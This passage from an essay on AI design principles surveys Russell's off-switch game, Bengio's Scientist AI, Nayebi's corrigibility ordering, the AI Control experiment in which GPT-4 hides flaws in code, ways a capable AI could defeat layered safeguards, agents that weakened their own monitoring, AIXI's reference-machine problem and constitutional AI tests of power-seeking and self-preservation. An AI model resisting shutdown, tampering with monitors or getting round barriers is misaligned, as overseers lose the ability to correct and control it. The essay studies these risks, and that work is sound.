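Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the idea of giving a machine a fixed goal at all. *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles:

- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
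- It is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
- Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell intended his principles mainly to guide developers, but the first describes the machine's own objective, so they mix design-time principles with goals. They are expected to give an uncertain machine a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, analyses this. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth minus 10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner always allows good plans and stops bad ones, it can expect 60% of 10, or 6 points.

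The advantage shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* points. If the error rate is above 40%, the robot does better by going ahead. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, even if the owner never makes mistakes. Russell's approach therefore assumes that the machine stays uncertain about the right things and has a good model of how people make mistakes.

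Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect it to learn the details from them. The AI might carefully study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but still resist attempts to stop it from drugging everyone, because it has no doubt about the goal, which the programmers defined wrongly. Russell's first principle avoids this error by referring to preferences instead of satisfaction. But the builders still have to specify how behaviour reveals preferences, and the machine may not question a mistake there.

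Russell's principles also conflict with the principle of separation from outcomes worse than death. Arbital argues that an early AGI should not try to learn human values in general, while Russell makes learning them the machine's central task. Which approach builders favor depends partly on whether they worry more about a machine that misunderstands people or one that understands them perfectly but has its goal reversed.

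### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues suggest not building agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world from observations and answers questions, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty, but doesn't act to achieve goals. Without goals, it would have no reason to protect itself or gather resources, so instrumental convergence would not apply.

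This approach assumes that a system can become extremely good at prediction without acquiring goals, and that people will be content with answers. If someone keeps asking the system which action would make the most money and automatically carries out each answer, the system and the person's automation together form an agent. Developers have a strong incentive to build such agents, and much of the recent progress in AI has come from training models on the results of their own actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows for the continued use of agents and recommends the Scientist AI as a guardrail for them. The Scientist AI could estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit.

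A guardrail of this kind is much better than nothing, but an agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes will tend to find actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates. Under the non-adversarial principle, designers should avoid this arrangement.

### Five values in strict order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) addresses the shutdown problem by giving an agent five separate utility functions in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing its task. Their weights are so far apart that no success at a lower level can make up for a failure at a higher one. For example, if a task earns at most 1 point and resisting shutdown loses 100 points, the agent can never come out ahead by resisting shutdown to finish the task.

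Soares and colleagues left open how much of its normal goal an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown function. Under the strict order, Nayebi's agent will give up all of it. The earlier worry about endless checking may then return, because the agent ranks keeping the switch accessible above having little impact.

Nayebi proves that the agent defers correctly in a version of the off-switch game where it cannot see everything. He extends the result to many steps and to agents that create other agents. If training gets each of the five functions nearly right and the agent plans nearly as well as possible, the probability of a safety violation stays below a calculable limit.

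These guarantees assume that the errors remain small in the situations the agent meets. A capable agent might look for unusual situations where its learned measure of truthfulness is wrong. Soares and colleagues raised the same objection to penalties for deception. Putting truthfulness above the task removes any reason to sacrifice truthfulness for the task, but the measure can still be inaccurate.

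*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also shows that if an attacker can modify an agent in any way, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Checking becomes feasible over a limited number of steps, so a builder might be able to certify an agent for its next thousand actions, but not for all time.

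### Safety in layers

All these proposals could fail, so some researchers prefer to assume that the AI may be working against people and surround it with independent protections. One participant in the 2022 exchange recommended controlled environments, limited access to information, extensive logging and automatic cut-offs. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested a version of this approach in *AI Control* (2023) by having GPT-4 play an untrustworthy programmer that tries to slip hidden flaws into code. A weaker model that they trusted tried to catch the flaws, with the help of a small number of human checks. The best arrangements caught far more flaws than simple ones, while still getting useful work from GPT-4.

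One argument for layered safeguards is that an AI is less likely to get past several barriers than one. If it has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each of three independent barriers, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. But a capable AI can look for one method that defeats them all, such as persuading the person who runs them. If it finds such a method one time in 50, the real risk is at least 20 times the calculated risk. Safeguards can also fail together when nobody is trying to defeat them, as when a single cause disabled both the main and backup computers on the Ariane 5 rocket.

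Arbital accepts layers of protection only as fallbacks. Nuclear engineers put a concrete containment shell around a reactor, but they still design the core not to melt down. Builders should likewise design an AI as if its barriers didn't exist, and then add the barriers anyway. The page's strictest test is whether the AI would still be safe if it suddenly became all-powerful. If only a lack of power prevents it from causing a disaster, the barriers have to hold every time against a system that may keep improving.

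This reply is strong for systems much more capable than the people guarding them, but it gives builders little help with current systems. Nobody can yet verify that a trained model would be safe with unlimited power, but teams can attack a set of barriers and count how many attacks succeed. OpenAI's agents that weakened their own monitoring are evidence for both views. They show that builders cannot assume a model will leave its safeguards alone, and that a safeguard an agent can access is weaker than it looks.

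The two views differ in practice on what developers should do when a barrier catches an AI trying to get out. On the layered view, the system has worked, and the developers can record the attempt, strengthen the barriers and perhaps keep using the model. On Arbital's view, the attempt shows that an assumption behind the design was false, and the developers should find out which one before they run the model again.

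## What a principle loses in guidance as it gains in generality

A principle that covers more systems usually rules out fewer designs for any one of them. The principle "The operators and the AGI should never come into conflict" covers far more systems than any formula for a shutdown button, but gives an engineer much less to work with. Many of the principles proposed since the 1950s have the same weakness.

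### Counting guidance in bits

Suppose a builder has ten yes-or-no decisions to make, such as whether to include a camera. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate designs. The guidance in a principle, measured in bits, is

guidance = log₂ (candidate designs ÷ designs the principle allows).

With 1,024 possible designs, a principle that excludes half of them gives one bit of guidance, and a principle that leaves only one gives ten bits. A principle that all the designs fit gives no guidance. This measure treats every design as a serious candidate, so it overstates the value of excluding designs that nobody would have built.

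Now suppose that all working warehouse robots share the same design choices for decisions one to six. A principle for warehouse robots can then give six bits. Suppose also that all working household robots share the same choices for decisions four to nine, and that these match the warehouse robots' choices for four to six. A single principle for both kinds can settle only those three decisions, so it gives three bits. Adding a third kind of robot may reduce this number or leave it unchanged, but cannot increase it, because the principle must still allow every design that works for the first two.

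A longer rule, such as "do this in a warehouse and that in a house", would keep all the guidance, but it would need a new clause for every kind of robot and would have none for unforeseen tasks, which matter most for AGI.

In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, Pfeifer and Bongard (2007) wanted a theory of intelligence that would cover ants, rats, humans, robots, and perhaps even mobile phones and wired T-shirts. They did not expect to derive a particular design from it, such as the one for the running robot Puppy. Such a design requires specific engineering knowledge, just as explaining how an ant finds its way home requires specific biological knowledge. The theory could offer only general guidelines, which is one reason they stated it as a set of design principles.

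Above these principles they placed broader ones. One is that intelligent agents comply with the rules of their surroundings and exploit those rules to behave in varied ways. A rock in a river obeys the laws of physics but doesn't exploit them for any purpose, while a robot that swims against the current towards a light does. The principle distinguishes the robot from the rock, but it may not distinguish any of the builder's 1,024 designs from the others.

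Their argument doesn't rule out a broad theory that gives detailed results. Newton's law of gravity covers both apples and planets, and it gives the path of either once someone supplies the masses, positions and speeds. Pfeifer and Bongard's principles also need outside facts, but they include no formula for turning those facts into a design.

### Generality, realism and precision

The ecologist Richard Levins described a related trade-off in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He wrote that a faithful model of several species evolving together might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, some of them taking a lifetime each. Biologists could not solve the equations, and a solution would mean nothing to them if they could. They therefore have to simplify, and Levins argued that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision at once. The last column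 of this table extends his three strategies to AGI.

| What the modeller gives up | Levins's example | A comparable proposal for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Fishery models that make precise predictions about one situation | A scaling law fitted to one model design and one kind of text |
| Realism | Predator and prey equations that ignore time lags, much as physicists ignore friction | AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run |
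| Precision | Graphs that show only whether one quantity rises or falls with another | Pfeifer and colleagues' principles for robots |

Levins also explained how general models lose information. One of his theorems is that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. An environment may be uncertain because it changes over time, is patchy or produces little food. The word "uncertainty" lets one theorem cover all three cases, but nobody can tell from it which one applies. The advice to "make the system robust" loses information in the same way. Broken sensors, dishonest users and unfamiliar tasks all require robustness, but each needs a different remedy.

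Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that the three qualities cannot always vary independently, so there is no necessary trade-off between them. Jay Odenbaugh defends Levins in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003). Levins had based his case on the complexity of living things and the severe limits of the people studying them. He replied to the criticism that he had never meant his three strategies to be a complete list. If the trade-off comes partly from human limits, faster computers and better measurements could ease it.

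### AIXI, one agent for every computable world

AIXI seems to escape the trade-off. It is meant for every environment a computer program could generate, yet a single formula specifies what it does. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and called the theory "parameter-free" in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he contrasted it with frameworks that leave gaps to fill in later.

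AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice at time *t* as

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aₜ, oₜ, rₜ | The action, observation and reward at time *t* |
| m | How many more steps ahead the agent plans |
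| arg max, max | Pick the action with the highest expected total, now and at each later step |
| Σ(oₜrₜ) | Add up over everything the agent might observe and earn at that step |
| [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] | The total reward in one possible future |
| U | The reference machine, a simple computer that can run any program |
| q | A program that might be generating the agent's world |
| Σ(q) | Add up over every program that, given the agent's actions, makes U output the agent's past observations and rewards and then those of the possible future |
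| ℓ(q) | The length of the program in bits |
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The program's weight, which halves with each extra bit |

Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Pulling a lever earns nothing if the shorter program is correct and 10 points if the longer one is. Leaving the lever alone earns 1 point either way. Pulling it earns 2 points on average, so AIXI pulls it, even though the simpler explanation predicts no reward.

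*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment.

No computer can carry out the formula exactly. Infinitely many programs could fit the agent's history, and because of the halting problem, no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever output the next observation. Even the planning takes far too much computation. With 4 actions and 10 possible combinations of observation and reward, looking ten steps ahead means considering 40¹⁰ futures, or about ten quadrillion.

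### What the approximations added

Veness and colleagues regard AIXI as a principle that defines the best behaviour with unlimited computing power and can guide the design of practical algorithms. They built the first workable approximation by replacing both the planning and learning halves of the formula. For planning, they used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on promising actions. For learning, they used context tree weighting, which combines many simple models that predict what comes next from what came just before, giving simpler models more weight.

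AIXI's formula shows that an agent needs to plan and to learn, but it doesn't specify an algorithm for either. Algorithms for both existed before AIXI. Builders also have to decide how far back the models look and how many futures to sample, and the formula contains neither number.

The result was still impressively general for its size. Hutter reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) argues that the method largely preserves AIXI's generality, but how much it preserves depends on the models. Veness and colleagues prove that a mixture of models predicts well if it includes a good model of the environment. If every model looks back only 100 steps, the mixture has no good model of a world where success depends on a password shown 1,000 steps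 earlier. Making AIXI possible to run therefore meant losing some generality. *From AGI to ASI* describes algorithms of this kind as still impractical in 2026.

### The choice hidden in the reference machine

The formula also doesn't specify U, the reference machine. Choosing one is like choosing a programming language, and the choice determines which worlds count as simple. For pure prediction this matters little in the long run, because changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such bound holds for AIXI.

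Suppose a robot expects to earn 2% of the maximum reward by staying in a corner. Leike and Hutter's method can produce a language that makes one strange world very easy to describe. In this world everything is normal while the robot stays in the corner, but if it leaves, it never earns anything again. With the right settings, AIXI gives this world a probability of about 99%. Leaving the corner is then worth at most about 1% of the maximum, even if the robot would earn the full reward in every other world. The robot therefore stays, and while it stays, it sees nothing that distinguishes the strange world from an ordinary one, so the probability never falls.

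The same construction works for any computable policy, as long as the agent expects the policy to keep earning more than a chosen minimum. For example, AIXI could predict only a third of the bits correctly in a task where random guessing would get half right. The language that causes this may not look very unusual. In the corner example, a program written for the ordinary machine needs only 7 extra bits to run on the bad one.

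Leike and Hutter also describe a language that makes every action look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime. Each program in this language starts with a code that scrambles the agent's actions. Averaged over all the codes, no action leads to better results than another, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike adds a language that stops a time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

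For an agent with a fixed lifetime, any policy is the only optimal one for some choice of the language U. The instruction "build AIXI" therefore gives no guidance until someone chooses U, and much of the guidance that seemed to come from the formula comes from that choice.

Nobody would choose these languages deliberately, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. A precise definition of "natural" would supply the missing guidance, but no one has found one. A builder could require a short translation into some trusted language, but would then have to choose that language. Adding more exploration also helps. One agent that explores more eventually does well on average whatever the language, but it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard but is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice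 of machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes much the same view.

### A test of short and detailed principles

A language model can also supply guidance that a principle leaves out, because it has learned from human writing what words like "harm" usually mean. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how far this goes. Their method, developed at Anthropic, replaces human judgements with those of a model that follows written principles:

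1. One model writes two answers to a question.
2. Another model picks the better answer according to a principle.
3. A third, the preference model, learns from many such choices to score answers.
4. A chatbot trains to earn high scores.

Four detailed principles targeted each of five traits: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. The general constitution consisted of nine ways of asking which answer was best for humanity, and two preference models used it. One trained on the same questions and answers as the detailed model, so that only the principles differed. The other trained on a more varied set of 97,706 questions.

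| Test | Result with the general principles |
|---|---|
| Nine sets of questions about the targeted traits, most with 1,000 questions | Slightly worse than the detailed principles on average |
| The set about insistence on an identity | Right nearly 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50% |
| 500 pairs of answers on which four people had agreed which was less harmful | Better than the detailed principles; the version trained on varied questions also beat a model trained on human judgements of help and harm |

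The detailed principles did better on the traits they named but worse on ordinary harmfulness, which they did not mention. This result shows the trade-off between content and scope in a real system. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the general principles did badly on identity because it is less obviously connected to the good of humanity.

The researchers also trained chatbots for 500 steps from the same starting point. Crowdworkers found the chatbot trained on the general principles and human judgements of helpfulness nearly as harmless as one trained on Anthropic's usual constitution. It also expressed much less interest in power or survival. A similar chatbot trained without the helpfulness judgements became evasive after about 250 steps, so the principle of doing what is "best for humanity" did not reliably make a chatbot useful.

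The general principles seemed to work only with the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. The next largest had 52 billion. This suggests that the same words give more guidance to a more capable model. But the detailed principles also worked much better with the largest model than with smaller ones.

These results are about the text that 2023 models produced, which may differ from what the models would have done. Kundu and colleagues also warned that the general approach leaves the meaning of "good for humanity" to the AI, whose interpretation will depend on the culture and language of its training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before people use the model. Like the reference machine in AIXI, the training data supply guidance that is missing from the written principle.

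*C3AI* (2025) also looked at which principles to keep, and trained a model on 15 selected from Anthropic's 58. The selection mixed broad principles, such as "Humanity First", with narrow ones, including several about sensitivity to particular cultures.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its general-access Claude models, deliberately combines general guidance with specific rules. Most of the document explains the considerations Claude should weigh, and the reasons for them, so that Claude can decide what to do in situations that rules would not cover. A much shorter part lists "hard constraints" that Claude should never violate, such as the ban on giving significant help to someone attempting an attack with biological weapons.

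Anthropic gives two main reasons for relying on judgement. The first is that it considers Claude highly capable, and people trust experienced professionals to use their judgement instead of following a checklist. The second is that a model trained to follow a narrow rule even where the rule does no good may learn something broader and worse. For example, a chatbot trained always to recommend professional help might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

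Firm rules are for cases where a mistake would be so severe that predictability matters more than getting every case right. They also protect against manipulation. A model that weighs every argument on its merits may eventually meet a clever argument for helping with a weapon. With a firm rule, it can admit that it has no answer and still refuse. Anthropic accepts that a hard constraint may occasionally give the wrong result, such as refusing a vaccine researcher's unusual but legitimate question.

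The hard constraints give almost no guidance in a conversation about cooking, because they rule out nothing Claude was likely to say. The general part gives some guidance in nearly every conversation, but two careful readers could disagree about whether a particular answer follows it. Even the hard constraints need some judgement, since someone has to decide what counts as "significant" help.

In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany says that many parts of Claude's constitution are broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but that it also provides concrete tools for interpreting them, including definitions, worked examples and a ranking of priorities. These tools give the principles more content by narrowing the range of reasonable readings. The constitution is also less general than it may sound, because some of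 Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it.

### Whether the trade-off is a law

Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access rights it needs, appears to be both broad and useful. If a computer has ten kinds of access right, each program could have any of 1,024 combinations. For a printing program that needs two of these rights, least privilege allows only that combination, so it gives the full ten bits of guidance. It also gives ten bits for a backup program, which needs a different combination. A rule that granted every program the same rights would have to include every right that any program needs, which might be all ten.

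This is possible because the advice depends on the job. The principle specifies which facts to look for and what to do with them, and the facts supply the rest of the guidance, as they do for Newton's law. A builder who cannot find the facts doesn't get the ten bits, and the facts become harder to find as agents become more general. It is easy to list the rights that a printing program needs, but an agent that runs a company might need almost any right at some point.

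Selection theorems cover agents with any architecture, and they reach strong conclusions by making narrow assumptions about worlds and tasks. Levins suggested checking whether such a result depends on its simplifications by deriving it from several models that simplify in different ways. The world-model theorems partly pass this check, because versions with different assumptions about what the agent sees reach similar conclusions. But all the versions assume worlds far simpler than ours, so their agreement cannot show that the result would hold in a realistic one.

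The trade-off is therefore a law only for principles that give the same advice in every case. Even then, a principle may cover more systems without giving less guidance. Conservation of energy applies to every machine ever built, yet it rules out any design that creates energy from nothing. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* reaches a similar conclusion about a related trade-off in science. In its three case studies, the best way to handle that trade-off depended heavily on context.

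### Layers of principles

Builders can also use several principles at different levels. Levins thought that a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models, some nested so that each explains terms that the model above it takes for granted. Similarly, a company might start from least privilege, add the rule that coding agents may not change the software that monitors them, and then list the folders that one agent may edit. If these steps reduce 1,024 designs to 512, then to 64 and finally to one, they provide one, three and six bits of guidance. The folder list provides most of the guidance but is the least likely to suit the next project.

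The top layer is still useful when circumstances change. Suppose an agent may not edit the folder called "monitor", and an engineer moves the monitoring software to another folder. The agent can now change the software without breaking the rule. An engineer who knows only the rule will see nothing wrong, but one who knows the reason for it will update the rule. Anthropic applies the same idea to its more specific guidelines for Claude, which it says should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

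A broad principle belongs at the top of such a set only if the narrower ones depend on it. One can test this by asking whether any of them would change if the broad principle were different. Arbital's requirement that a principle have already informed several specific proposals is a version of this test.

The narrower principles rarely follow from the broad one by logic alone, because each adds assumptions. Lenat and Feigenbaum's knowledge principle, for example, has held up much better than their advice to enter the knowledge by hand. Builders therefore have to test each principle separately, since the success of one is only weak evidence for the others.
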